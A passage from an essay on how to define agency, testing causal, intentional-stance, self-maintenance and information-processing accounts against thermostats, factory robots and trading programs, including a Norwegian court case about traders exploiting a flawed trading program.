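The thermostat, which Poole and Mackworth's textbook counts as an agent, fails this test when considered on its own. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was too cold, making the room even colder. But if the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have built the thermostat to switch it on when the room was too hot. Kenton and his colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is one.

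They reach a similar verdict on reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error with a numerical reward. The training process counts as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. Once training has stopped and the policy is frozen, the program generally doesn't count, because it can no longer adapt to a change in what its actions do. They point out that people can easily be told in plain language that the consequences of an action have changed. A frozen program that could take in such a message and act on it would presumably be an exception, since its behaviour would adapt even though its stored numbers stayed the same.

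The causal test has moved far enough from the participant's definition to give a different answer for the picking robot. Suppose the robot's program learned to score grasps from thousands of trials with a two-fingered gripper and has since stopped learning. The robot still chooses each grasp by a predicted consequence, so the participant would call it an agent. But if the factory replaces the fingers with a suction cup, the program keeps favouring parts with edges that fingers can hold. Its predictions no longer match the results of its actions, and it has no way to correct them. Under the causal test, it isn't an agent unless it keeps learning from its failures.

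### The quoting program under the test

The quoting program is a useful case because its formula is public and one can calculate what it would do. Avellaneda and Stoikov (2008), in *High-frequency trading in a limit order book*, write the centre of its quotes as

```
r = s − q × γ × σ² × (T − t)
```

If the market price s is 100, holdings q are 2 shares, risk aversion γ is 0.1, the variance σ² is 4 and half the trading period is left (T − t = 0.5), then r = 100 − 2 × 0.1 × 4 × 0.5 = 99.6.

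A second formula gives the gap between the buying and the selling price:

```
gap = γ × σ² × (T − t) + (2/γ) × ln(1 + γ/k)
```

The constant k sets how quickly trades become less frequent as a quote moves away from the market price. At k = 1.5, the value in Avellaneda and Stoikov's simulations, a quote one unit from the market price attracts about 22% as many trades as a quote at the market price. With these numbers, the gap between the program's buying and selling prices is 1.49, so it offers to buy at 98.85 and to sell at 100.35.

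Suppose that other traders become more sensitive to price and k doubles to 3. A quote one unit away attracts only about 5% as many trades as one at the market price. The centre stays at 99.6, because k doesn't appear in the first formula, but the best gap shrinks to 0.86, so the best quotes are 99.17 to buy and 100.03 to sell. A program with k fixed at 1.5 in its code keeps quoting 98.85 and 100.35. Its actions now affect the world differently but its policy hasn't changed, so it isn't an agent under the causal test.

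Another version of the program might record how often traders accept its quotes at various distances, estimate k from the record and recalculate the gap. After enough trades, its estimate would approach 3. With the same market price, holdings and time left, it would then quote about 99.17 and 100.03 instead of 98.85 and 100.35. This version passes because its policy changes when the effect of its actions changes.

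The fixed version still responds to its own holdings, which is why the quoting program easily passed the tests drawn from the 1943 paper and from Franklin and Graesser. But a change in holdings only gives the same formula a different input. The difference would show if a fault made the exchange deliver shares to the program whenever it sold and take them away whenever it bought. With 2 shares too many, the program would lower its quotes to encourage buyers, receive more shares, lower its quotes again and accumulate more and more shares, like the thermostat with the reversed heater.

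The version that estimates k would do no better here, because k isn't what has gone wrong. A human market maker would notice the mysterious shares within minutes and phone the exchange. Yet that version of the program passes the test, because under Kenton and his colleagues' procedure a single change that alters the policy is enough to draw an arrow. A list of the changes a program would adapt to would be more informative.

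Even a program that never adapts can do well with the formulas. Avellaneda and Stoikov simulated 1,000 runs with γ at 0.1, and their strategy made an average profit of 65.0, with a standard deviation of 6.6. A strategy that centred its quotes on the market price regardless of its holdings made slightly more, 68.4, but with a standard deviation of 12.7. Their strategy therefore made a little less profit with much steadier results, a trade-off that a cautious trader who looked ahead would accept. A program that applies the formulas gets this benefit without looking ahead itself, because the two mathematicians did that when they derived them.

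The formulas would also have been different if the mathematicians had believed something else about how quotes lead to trades. Avellaneda and Stoikov note that the gap doesn't depend on the trader's holdings only because they assumed that trades fall away exponentially with distance. So the fixed program fails the test on its own, but together with its authors it passes. The same pattern holds for all four machines, provided that none of them learns on the job:

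| Machine | Change in what its actions do | Response of the machine | Response of the people behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay robot | New clamps hold every panel five millimetres further left | Repeats the old path | Technician teaches a new path |
| Picking robot | A suction cup replaces the fingers | Scores grasps as before | Engineers retrain the program |
| Order-slicing program | Orders of 2,000 shares begin to move the price | Sends 2,000 shares a minute | Trader chooses a longer schedule |
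| Quoting program | Other traders become more sensitive to price | Uses the old gap | Developers change the constant |

### Where the system ends

If counting the designers as part of a machine changes whether it is an agent, we must decide what the machine includes before we can say whether it is one. Counting the designers also means that nearly everything people make passes the test. A mousetrap wouldn't change if mice learned to avoid it, but its manufacturer would redesign it, so the two together pass. However, the manufacturer would pass without the mousetrap, and it is hard to see what the mousetrap contributes.

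Kenton and colleagues accept that whether something counts as an agent depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. They admit that considering how a system came about may seem inconvenient, but they think it is an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This reply works better for reinforcement learning than for the mousetrap. A training process can adapt a policy to a new environment without anyone working out what the new policy should be, so the agency in the combined system isn't simply the engineers'. The technician does all the adapting for the replay robot.

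The labels also depend on which variables a modeller includes, even for the same events. Kenton and his colleagues give the example of a thermometer that is built from a designer's blueprint and gives correct readings. A modeller who includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the correctness of the readings will label the blueprint a decision and correctness its goal. A modeller who leaves out the blueprint will label the thermometer a decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. A modeller who leaves out only correctness will label the blueprint a decision and the thermometer its goal. Kenton and his colleagues find none of these descriptions unreasonable, and treat the choice of variables as a frame in which to model the system.

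This doesn't make the test arbitrary, because two people who agree on the variables and on how to change them should get the same result from the same experiment. They can still disagree about the variables, however. A reader of the paper argued in an online discussion that the hardest part is deciding what counts as a policy, which must be done before the test can begin. The reader asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen, and doubted that such questions had objectively right answers.

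The version of the quoting program that estimates k raises the same problem. Because its code never changes, one could describe it as having a single fixed policy that maps its whole trading history to a pair of quotes, and under that description it doesn't adapt.

One of the paper's authors answered that repetition provides a natural way to separate a program's policy from its ordinary variables. The paper's example is a program that repeatedly chooses among several options and receives a reward each time. Its choice and reward in each round are ordinary variables. Its policy is the rule it brings to the next round. This rule depends on earlier rewards, so a change in the rewards that the options give will change the policy. If each pair of quotes is a round, the estimate of k belongs to the policy, and the trading program adapts. This answer is reasonable for a machine that does the same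 thing thousands of times a day, but it is less helpful for an action that happens only once.

The author replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a "decision" by evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. The ant's agency is probably inherited too. But the author hoped to find a way to identify "proper agents", which are agents in themselves and don't just inherit their agency from evolution, design or training. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. The author described these thoughts as half-developed. The quoting program that estimates k would be hard to classify this way, because it adapts to new market conditions without help, but only by changing the one number its programmers left open.

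## The view that agency depends on how a system is best described

The workings of the quoting program that estimates k do not clearly settle whether it is an agent. Some philosophers and computer scientists instead call a system an agent if an observer trying to predict or explain its behaviour would describe it best as pursuing a goal. The system need not contain a model of the world, and the observer need not look inside it.

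### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the best-known version of this idea. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, one uses the thing's materials and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, one ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will do what its maker intended. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, its design no longer helps predict what it will do, and one has to use the physical stance.

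Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats a system as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. For example, they can predict that a chess computer won't take a knight if doing so would lose it a rook a few moves later. They can do this without seeing its code, by supposing that it sees the danger and wants to keep the rook. In a typical position, this reasoning narrows a great many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen plausible ones.

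Dennett claimed that there is nothing more to having beliefs than being reliably predictable when treated as a rational agent. He was writing about belief, but because this strategy assumes a rational agent, it also offers a test of agency.

The stance helps more with some of the four example machines than with others. Someone who has never seen the quoting program's formula can predict that it will lower both prices when it holds too many shares, by supposing that it wants to get rid of them. But someone who supposes that the replay robot wants to weld the seam will wrongly expect the arm to follow a panel that has slipped five millimetres. The design stance works better here. The order-slicing program is also easier to predict from its schedule than from a supposed wish for a good price.

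### What a thermostat believes

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defended ascribing beliefs to simple machines. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he distinguished whether such an ascription is legitimate from whether it is useful. It is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine.

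McCarthy's example was a simple thermostat. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on.

McCarthy thought ascribing beliefs and a goal to a thermostat was legitimate but of only "modest" benefit, because one can understand a thermostat without doing so. One benefit is that the same beliefs and goal fit all thermostats, even though they measure temperature by different mechanisms. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither was mistaken, and the cause was a stuck valve, but talking about beliefs had helped him list the possible faults.

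Dennett called the thermostat a "degenerate" case. Its beliefs are barely about heat, because an engineer could connect the same mechanism to different parts and have it control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He imagined adding an eye that recognises shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to choose and buy fuel. With each addition, it becomes harder to use the device for anything but heating a room, and more reasonable to say it has beliefs about the room's temperature.

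*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a more exact reason why the thermostat is a borderline case. One can describe it as a mechanism that starts heating when the temperature is below the setting, or as an agent that keeps the temperature close to the setting, and the two descriptions are about equally simple. For a falling stone, the mechanical description is simpler. Newton's laws give the stone's whole path, whereas saying that it "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola.

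### Agents and devices

Orseau and his co-authors turned this comparison into a calculation. They call a system a *device* when they describe it directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* when they describe it by the goal it pursues. The calculation has four steps.

1. Record what the system senses and what it does at each moment.
2. List the possible device rules and give each a weight. For each rule, calculate how probable it makes the recorded actions, then take the weighted average.
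3. List the possible goals and give each a weight. For each goal, work out the best action at every moment, and assume that an agent usually takes it but sometimes takes another. Calculate how probable this makes the recorded actions, and take the weighted average again.
4. Compare the two averages with Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of evidence.

If "agent" and "device" start with a probability of one half each, the result is

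```
probability of "agent" = A / (A + D)
```

where A is the average probability of the recorded actions for agents and D is the average for devices. The researchers also describe a version in which simpler rules and goals start with more weight, so that each extra bit in a description's length halves its weight.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons. A goal was to reach one of the balloons. A device rule chose the next move from the last move and the kind of square in front (empty, a wall or one of the four balloons). This gives 24 possible situations and about 10^14 fixed rules. The experimenter could make the triangle follow any path, and the method calculated whether a goal or a device rule described that path better. The ratios below come from the probabilities they reported.

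| Path of the triangle | Better description | How many times more probable it made the path |
|---|---|---|
| Round in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million |
| Along the walls, turning when one is in front | Device | Over 10 million |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 |
| 100 random moves | Device | About 12 |

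The clumsy path to the blue balloon gave more evidence of agency than the straight path to the magenta one. The blue balloon was hard to reach, and a triangle that simply reacted to the next square would rarely get there. "Device" described the random moves better than the alternative did, but this means little, because giving each possible move a probability of one in four would have predicted them slightly better than either description.

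On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned back towards a different one. If an agent had to keep one goal throughout, the device description made this path about a trillion times more probable than the agent description did. When the researchers allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent description became about 700 trillion times more probable than the device description. The triangle's moves were the same in both cases, so the result changed only because the observer considered a different set of agents.

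These are demonstrations in a toy world where the observer knows every goal in advance. The researchers suggested comparing the method's results with human judgements, but they did not do this in the paper.

They also discuss a Go-playing network, on which their view differs more sharply from the previous two. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contained a neural network that proposed moves. The network could play at a high level even without the program's search through possible continuations. Used this way, it only reacted to the board, and its stored numbers were fixed during play, so it would generally fail both the 2012 participant's definition and the causal test. But a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal. On Orseau and his co-authors' view, there is therefore a strong case for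 describing the network in terms of its goal, even though it is purely reactive.

### Watching two robots while the parts move

The same method applies to the replay robot and the picking robot. The numbers in this example are invented. Each robot works at a bench with five marked places, A to E, and has so far reached for a part at A. An observer now moves the part to B, then C, then D, and records where the arm goes each time.

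The observer starts with a probability of one half that the arm is an agent. An agent wants to reach the part, so it goes there with probability 0.9 and to each of the other four places with probability 0.025. For a device, the observer gives equal weight to two possible rules. The first rule sends the arm to A with probability 0.9 and to each other place with probability 0.025, wherever the part is. The second is a table that lists a destination for each position of the part. The observer knows nothing about the table's entries, so it gives each destination a probability of 0.2.

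When the part moves to B, the replay robot still goes to A and the picking robot goes to B:

```
Replay robot goes to A
  as an agent:  0.025
  as a device:  0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55
  probability of "agent" = 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.55) = 0.043

Picking robot goes to B
  as an agent:  0.9
  as a device:  0.5 × 0.025 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1125
  probability of "agent" = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1125) = 0.89
```

If the replay robot keeps going to A and the picking robot keeps following the part, the probabilities move quickly apart.

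| Moves of the part | Replay robot: probability of "agent" | Picking robot: probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One | 0.043 | 0.89 |
| Two | 0.0015 | 0.976 |
| Three | 0.00004 | 0.995 |

The observer learns this only by moving the part, because a robot that wants to reach the part and a robot that always goes to A do the same thing as long as the part stays at A.

The picking robot's score also depends on which device rules the observer considered. "Go wherever the camera shows a part" is a simple rule too, and it makes exactly the same predictions as the goal. If the observer adds it and gives each of the three rules a third of the device weight, the probability of "agent" after three moves is only about 0.75, and further moves can't raise it above that. The robot is then in the same position as the thermostat, because the remaining preference for "agent" comes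 from how the observer divided the weights and isn't evidence about the robot.

Suppose the task were harder, with the parts in a tangle or against the wall of the bin, so that only one or two of the eight grasps would work. A list of the robot's reactions would need a new entry for each arrangement, but its goal of getting a part out would stay the same. If the robot still usually found a grasp that worked, the goal would describe its behavior better than the list.

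### The choice of a reference frame

The observer in this example had to decide what the robot's goal might be and what would count as a reaction. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every judgement about agency rests on choices like these. They take four conditions for agency from earlier philosophical work and argue that applying any of them requires a further choice. They call these choices together a reference frame.

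- An agent needs a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. A person using a stick can count as an agent with or without the stick.
- It must be the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its wings, but a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it is not the source of its own fall. Telling the two apart formally requires a choice of causal variables, which Kenton and his colleagues had already pointed out.
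- It must have a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° might have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. One needs some principle for dismissing goals like the rock's.
- It must adapt its behaviour in pursuit of the goal. A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs, which looks adaptive, but it always gives the same output for the same input, which doesn't.

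The replay robot meets or fails most of these conditions depending on the frame.

| Condition | Frame that favours agency | Frame that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The arm and its controller are one system | The arm is only part of a system that includes the technician |
| Source of action | The controller drives the motors | The technician who taught the path causes the movements |
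| Goal | To reach each taught pose | To weld the seam wherever it lies |
| Adaptation | The push of the motors varies with the encoder readings | The path stays the same wherever the panel is |

Abel and colleagues argue for this philosophically and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to later work. Their examples make a convincing case that judging whether a system is an agent requires a choice. They also make the stronger claim that the choices are arbitrary. But a choice can have a good reason behind it. A town's distance depends on where one measures from, and a traveller has a good reason to measure from where she is. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, and mention Dennett's criterion of usefulness as one possible principle. If such a principle worked, the choices would no longer be arbitrary.

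### A trading program in court

A Norwegian criminal case shows why such a choice can matter. Pedersen's *The Case of the Stupid Robot* describes how two day traders at the Oslo Stock Exchange independently found the same flaw in a trading program owned by the company Timber Hill. The program, which the judgments call a robot, raised its price after each purchase of certain rarely traded shares, however few the buyer had taken.

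The traders bought a large block of shares from the program, made several tiny purchases to push up the price, and then sold the shares back. In an invented example, a trader might buy 10,000 shares at 10.00, use ten small purchases to lift the price to 10.50, and sell the block for a gain of about 5,000. Sometimes the traders did the reverse, making small sales to lower the price before a large purchase. An alarm at the exchange eventually exposed the pattern, and Timber Hill corrected the program.

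Prosecutors charged the traders with market manipulation, and the Oslo District Court convicted them in 2010. The court treated the traders as the active parties who had caused the price changes, and the program as something that merely responded. The defence had argued that Timber Hill had issued the new prices itself, and that the court should treat the program like a human trader. A human would have learned from such mistakes, the defence said, so it would be unreasonable to call the trades misleading just because a program had not.

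Pedersen finds a tension in the conviction. If the program was a mere instrument with mechanical reflexes, it is hard to see how anyone could have deceived it. The court replied that the charge concerned misleading the market, but it also found that the traders did this by misleading Timber Hill. The defence had a similar difficulty, because it compared the program to a human trader but blamed its actions on bad programming.

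The Court of Appeal acquitted both traders. It agreed that they had intended and caused the price changes, but stressed that every trade was real and that the program couldn't interpret trades properly because it didn't factor in their size. Timber Hill's employees had also failed to step in.

In 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two. Judge Webster, for the majority, thought the trades fit the wording of the law, but hesitated to punish investors for adapting to a company's preprogrammed trading pattern. A company that profits from automated trading also takes the risk that others will exploit its flaws. Judge Tønder, dissenting, refused to treat a faulty program like a human trader. A human would soon have stopped trading this way, and in his view the defendants alone were responsible for the artificial prices.

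Pedersen concludes that whether to see the program as an instrument or an independent actor is a choice with legal consequences. In one place he writes that the Supreme Court's reasoning for the acquittal treats the program as just another trader, and in another that the court saw it as an instrument of the real traders at Timber Hill. The two readings are compatible if the program's trades counted as genuine trades but the company was responsible for them.

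The judges didn't disagree about what the program did. The defendants had made money by finding a better description of it than "a trader who wants to make a profit". The description "raises its price after every purchase, whatever the size" was short and let them predict exactly what would happen next. Treating the program as a device was therefore better for predicting what it would do in those shares. The courts, however, had to decide who should bear the consequences, and the best description for prediction needn't be the best for that.

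### Whether anything can be an agent

If agency depends on how a system is described, it may seem that anything can be an agent. Dennett raised this objection himself, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

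He answered that the description doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict. We knew that the lectern would do nothing and invented the beliefs to fit. We may adopt the intentional stance towards anything we like, but he held that the facts about whether the stance succeeds are "perfectly objective".

A critic can reply that even this success depends on the observer's ignorance, since an engineer doesn't need to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat and a sufficiently clever Martian wouldn't need to ascribe them to us. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. They would still miss a pattern if they didn't see that many other movements, even by other people, would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market. That pattern exists even if an observer can predict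 the broker's movements without it.

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett made this answer more precise. Listing the colour of every dot in a picture made of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits. If the dots form black bars with a few errors, describing the bars and listing the errors takes fewer bits. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has thought of that description.

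A record of the picking robot's behaviour can illustrate this, again with invented numbers. Identifying one of eight grasps takes 3 bits, so a plain list of 1,000 grasps takes 3,000 bits. If the description "it takes the grasp most likely to lift a part" is right 900 times, an efficient code needs only about 750 bits to record when it was right and which grasps the robot took when it was wrong. Using the description therefore makes the total shorter than the plain list if stating it takes fewer than 2,250 bits. For the lectern, "it stays where it is" already covers the whole record, so adding beliefs and desires only makes the description longer.

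*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter standard, under which a short program should be able to compute the interpretation of a physical system as having a given pattern. One could presumably interpret the movements of a rock's atoms as a game of chess, but the program that translated them into moves would have to contain the game.

These replies show that some descriptions are better than others, but a description's length doesn't measure the computation needed to use it. The 750 bits for the picking robot, for example, leave out the work of finding the grasp most likely to succeed. Orseau and colleagues recognise that if device descriptions are penalised for computing time but agent descriptions aren't penalised for planning, everything may look like an agent, so they suggest a heavier penalty on the length of goals to compensate. If computing time isn't counted at all, one can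 rewrite any agent as a device by putting a planner into its rule, which adds at most the fixed length of the planner.

Such choices matter most for simple machines, because a small change in the accounting can outweigh the difference between two one-line descriptions. McCarthy compared ascribing beliefs to solving a coded message. People almost never find two different solutions that both make sense, unless the message is very short. He therefore doubted that systems of practical interest would allow radically different ascriptions that were equally good. But a thermostat, or a replay robot whose panel never moves, is like a very short message, because it does so little that different ascriptions may fit it equally well.

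## The view that an agent needs goals of its own or real alternatives

A thermostat's owner chooses the temperature, and a trading firm decides what its quoting program is for. Definitions that count such devices as agents allow an agent's goals to be set by others. Some philosophers and scientists hold instead that an agent's goals must arise from the agent itself, or that an agent must be able to refrain from what it does. None of the four example machines seems to meet either requirement, which makes this view the strongest case that factory robots and trading programs are not agents.

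### Goals that arise from the system itself

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) start from a rough description of an agent as a system that does something by itself, in an environment, according to certain goals or norms. They turn this into three conditions and argue that a system is an agent if and only if it meets all three.

*Individuality* means that the system itself defines the boundary between it and its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. Robots are individuals in much the same way. Their parts are mechanically connected, and the whole does something that a designer finds useful. Following the philosopher Hans Jonas, Barandiaran and his co-authors say that people *accord* an identity to an artefact, whereas an organism has its own. They add that if a system needs an observer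 to draw its boundary, the observer must be an individual too. If that observer also needed an observer, the explanation would never end, so some things must draw their own boundaries.

*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is the active source of what happens between it and its environment. This is surprisingly hard to define. One might say that an agent supplies the energy for its actions, but a gliding bird lets the wind do nearly all the work. One might look for statistical signs that the system influences its environment more than the reverse, but a diver and a person who falls off a cliff differ physically for only a split second. Barandiaran and colleagues settle for something weaker, which in simplified form looks like this:

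```
change in the system       = F(system, environment)
change in the environment  = G(system, environment)
change in some conditions  = H(system), at certain times
```

The first two lines describe the system and its environment in the same way, since each affects the other. The third line distinguishes them, because the system changes some of the conditions under which the two interact. The diver, for example, uses her legs to go from standing on rock to falling through air, and gravity then pulls her down.

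*Normativity* means that the interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that arises from the system. A planet can't fail to obey the law of gravity. An observer can judge a machine's behaviour good or bad by her own standards, but this doesn't give the machine a standard of its own.

The following cases from the paper show why all three conditions are needed.

| Case | Individual | Active source | Norm of its own | Agent |
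|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Why a cell passes and a robot fails

A proto-cell is a set of chemical reactions inside a membrane, simpler than any bacterium. The reactions produce the membrane, which holds together the ingredients they need to continue. The proto-cell may also pump charged particles out through the membrane to control the concentration inside. If the pumping fails and the membrane bursts, the reactions stop and the proto-cell no longer exists. Success and failure therefore depend on what the proto-cell needs to continue, even if nobody is observing it.

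Barandiaran and colleagues build their full definition on this example. They define an agent as a network of processes, each of which depends on another process in the network and helps to sustain another. Any of these processes would run down if isolated from the rest. The network also adjusts its interactions with the environment in ways that help keep some of the processes going.

The picking robot can tell a bracket from a bolt, which no bacterium can do, but it isn't a network of this sort. Its motors don't produce the arm, and its grasps don't keep its program in existence. The factory can switch it off for a weekend without changing it. A failed grasp delays the factory by a few seconds but doesn't harm the robot. For the same reason, the quoting program isn't such a network either, however well it trades. *Defining Agency* concludes that a system that only optimises a function fixed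 from outside shouldn't serve as a model of agency, and the Avellaneda–Stoikov formula is such a function.

The definition doesn't require an agent to be alive. Tomczyk makes this point in *I Act Therefore I Live?* and argues that the approach can establish agency for systems that contain humans without being human, such as groups. A trading firm might then have a better claim to agency than its trading program, because the firm replaces staff and computers as they leave or break and has to earn enough to keep doing so. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025), however, treats agency as a form of organised autonomy that ranges from the proto-cell to the human being.

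A program might come close to meeting the definition. Suppose a firm gives its quoting program an account from which the program must pay for its own server, and the server stops if the money runs out. The trading and the server now keep each other going, so a bad trade threatens the program as well as the firm. The program doesn't build or repair the server, and the firm could remove the threat by topping up the account. Neither fact clearly disqualifies the program, since a bacterium doesn't make the sugar it lives on and a scientist can always add more. The definition requires only that an agent help to maintain *some* of its own processes, so it is hard to say exactly what this program lacks. Barandiaran and his co-authors call their definition incomplete and expect to revise it.

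### The power to refrain

On one view, to act is to exercise a power that one could have refrained from exercising at that moment. Philosophers call this a two-way power. A person in a chair has the power to stand up, but she can also stay seated, and it seems to be up to her which she does. A lump of sugar's power to dissolve is different, because nothing about the sugar lets it stay solid in water. *Agency as a Two-Way Power* (Steward 2020) defends the idea of a two-way power against a recent objection.

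The replay robot's powers are like the sugar's. If the robot is switched on and working properly, and the arm has reached pose 40, it moves to pose 41. A technician can stop it, but the robot can't refrain from moving. Adding a sensor that makes the arm wait when no panel is present wouldn't give it that ability, although the waiting would look more like refraining. The arm would have to wait when the sensor detected no panel, just as it has to move when there is one. Only one outcome would be possible in each situation, whereas the person in the chair is supposed to have two possible outcomes in the same situation.

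The picking robot scores eight possible grasps and always takes the one with the highest score. Because the same picture always produces the same scores, the robot could have taken another grasp only in the sense that it would have done so if the picture had been different. Some philosophers think people need alternatives only in this conditional sense. If they are right, the robot has alternatives, but so does a thermostat, which would have left the heater off if the room had been warmer.

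Steward's account requires real alternatives in the stronger sense. In a 2012 book, she argued that an agent *settles* whether something happens, which is impossible if earlier events have already determined it. On this view, nothing could be an agent in a fully deterministic world. Her account extends agency to quite simple animals.

Adding randomness to a machine wouldn't give it more control. An engineer could use a truly random device to make the picking robot take its second-best grasp one time in ten. Two outcomes would then be possible for the same picture, but the device would settle which one occurred. Critics of Steward's position ask why an undetermined human decision is any better. She has to say that the person settles the matter, and that this differs both from prior causes settling it and from nothing settling it.

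Her 2020 paper answers an objection from the philosopher Kim Frost. On a common view, a power is defined by what it is a power to do. If a single description covers both ways of exercising a two-way power, the power looks like an ordinary one-way power. If no single description covers both, it looks like two one-way powers side by side.

The picking robot fits the first half of this dilemma. "Takes the highest-scoring grasp" covers everything it does, so its eight options amount to one power with one kind of result. But a critic can try to describe people the same way. If "does what seems best to her" covers both standing up and staying seated, the person in the chair also has a one-way power, with a more complicated trigger. Steward rejects the conclusion that two-way powers reduce to one-way powers in this way. Anyone who accepts it has one less reason to distinguish the person from the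 robot.

In *Two-Way Powers as Derivative Powers*, Buckareff raises two further problems for theories on which two-way powers can't be reduced to anything simpler. First, these theories lack an adequate account of how an agent's reasons explain what she does. If she could have stood up or stayed seated with exactly the same reasons, it is unclear how those reasons explain why she stood up. Second, he argues that such powers commit their defenders to substance dualism, the view that a mind is a different kind of thing from a body. Few scientists would accept dualism in order to deny that a welding robot is an agent.

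### Two recent tests that exclude the thermostat

Two recent proposals set a threshold above the thermostat without requiring a self-maintaining body or an undetermined choice. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look at whether a system's way of processing information changes. They distinguish three classes, which one can write as follows if one leaves out random noise:

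```
Class I:   output = gain × input
Class II:  output = T(input), where the rule T stays fixed
Class III: output = T(input), and past outputs help to change T
```

A Class I system has no memory and only scales its input up or down. A Class II system transforms its input more thoroughly and may remember earlier inputs, but the rule it follows stays the same. A Class III system changes its rule as a result of its own activity. Kagan and his co-authors hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III isn't sufficient. They want agency to be a feature of the system, so they reject Abel and colleagues' claim that it depends on a frame of reference.

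To show that the classes can be measured, they simulated three devices and fed each the same alternating signal. A switch representing a thermostat responded instantly. A memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it, responded with a delay, but the relation between its input and output settled into a loop that repeated every cycle. In a modified memristor that adjusted its own sensitivity, the loop drifted from cycle to cycle.

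Kagan and colleagues sort real devices less neatly. The simulated switch changed on a timer regardless of its input, so it is more like the order-slicing program than a thermostat that reads room temperature. In Class I, one should also be able to work out the input from the output, but one can't work out the temperature from "heater on". They put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although these are usually two names for the same thing. Either way, the thermostat is below Class III.

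Recurrent neural networks pose a more serious difficulty. They carry an internal state from one step to the next, and the paper gives them as an example of Class III. After training, such a network can run with fixed connections while its state changes. The same is true of the ordinary memristor, which is in Class II. The classification therefore depends on where one draws the line between rule and state, much as the causal test depended on what one counted as the quoting program's policy.

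Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, sets out an "agenthood minimum" as part of a theory of personal AI assistants. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. A system must have five elements, each at least in part:

- a standing intent, meaning a commitment that lasts over time
- perception of its situation
- appraisal of how much the situation matters
- selection of behaviour within constraints
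- feedback that leads it to revise what it does.

Most of the excluded systems fail the appraisal requirement. An appraisal must draw on something beyond the current input, such as memory or the expected result of a possible action, and must weigh the situation instead of testing a fixed rule. A thermostat keeps a set temperature, but it only compares the room with that setting. Dias Ferreira therefore calls it a "delegated system", meaning that someone has given it a task but it isn't organised enough to be an agent. Scheduled automation rules typically count as delegated systems too.

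Neither paper discusses the four example machines, but their criteria suggest the following results.

| Machine | Class III? | Agenthood minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Replay robot | No. The joint loops remember past errors, but their rule is fixed | No. Nothing weighs the state of the weld |
| Order-slicing program | No. The clock sets off each order by a fixed rule | No. It is a scheduled rule |
| Picking robot | Only if it goes on learning from its grasps | Doubtful. It weighs expected results, but without learning it revises little |
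| Quoting program | Only if it re-estimates how traders respond to its prices | Borderline. It weighs its holdings against risk and time, but by one formula |

The case for agency is strongest for the quoting program that estimates k from its own trades. Its quotes produce the data that change its later quotes, which is the kind of loop Class III requires. Whether its formula "appraises" anything is a matter of judgement. Dias Ferreira recommends flagging any case in which one such judgement decides whether a system counts as an agent.

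The agenthood minimum sets strict requirements for how a system is organised, but it allows the system's goals to come from someone else. In this theory, an agent is autonomous if nobody retains authority over its pursuit of its goals, even if somebody else gave it those goals. A self-driving car whose owner sets the destination and can override the trip is a delegated agent, if it meets the minimum. If the quoting program is an agent, it is also a delegated one, because the firm can change its task or withdraw it.

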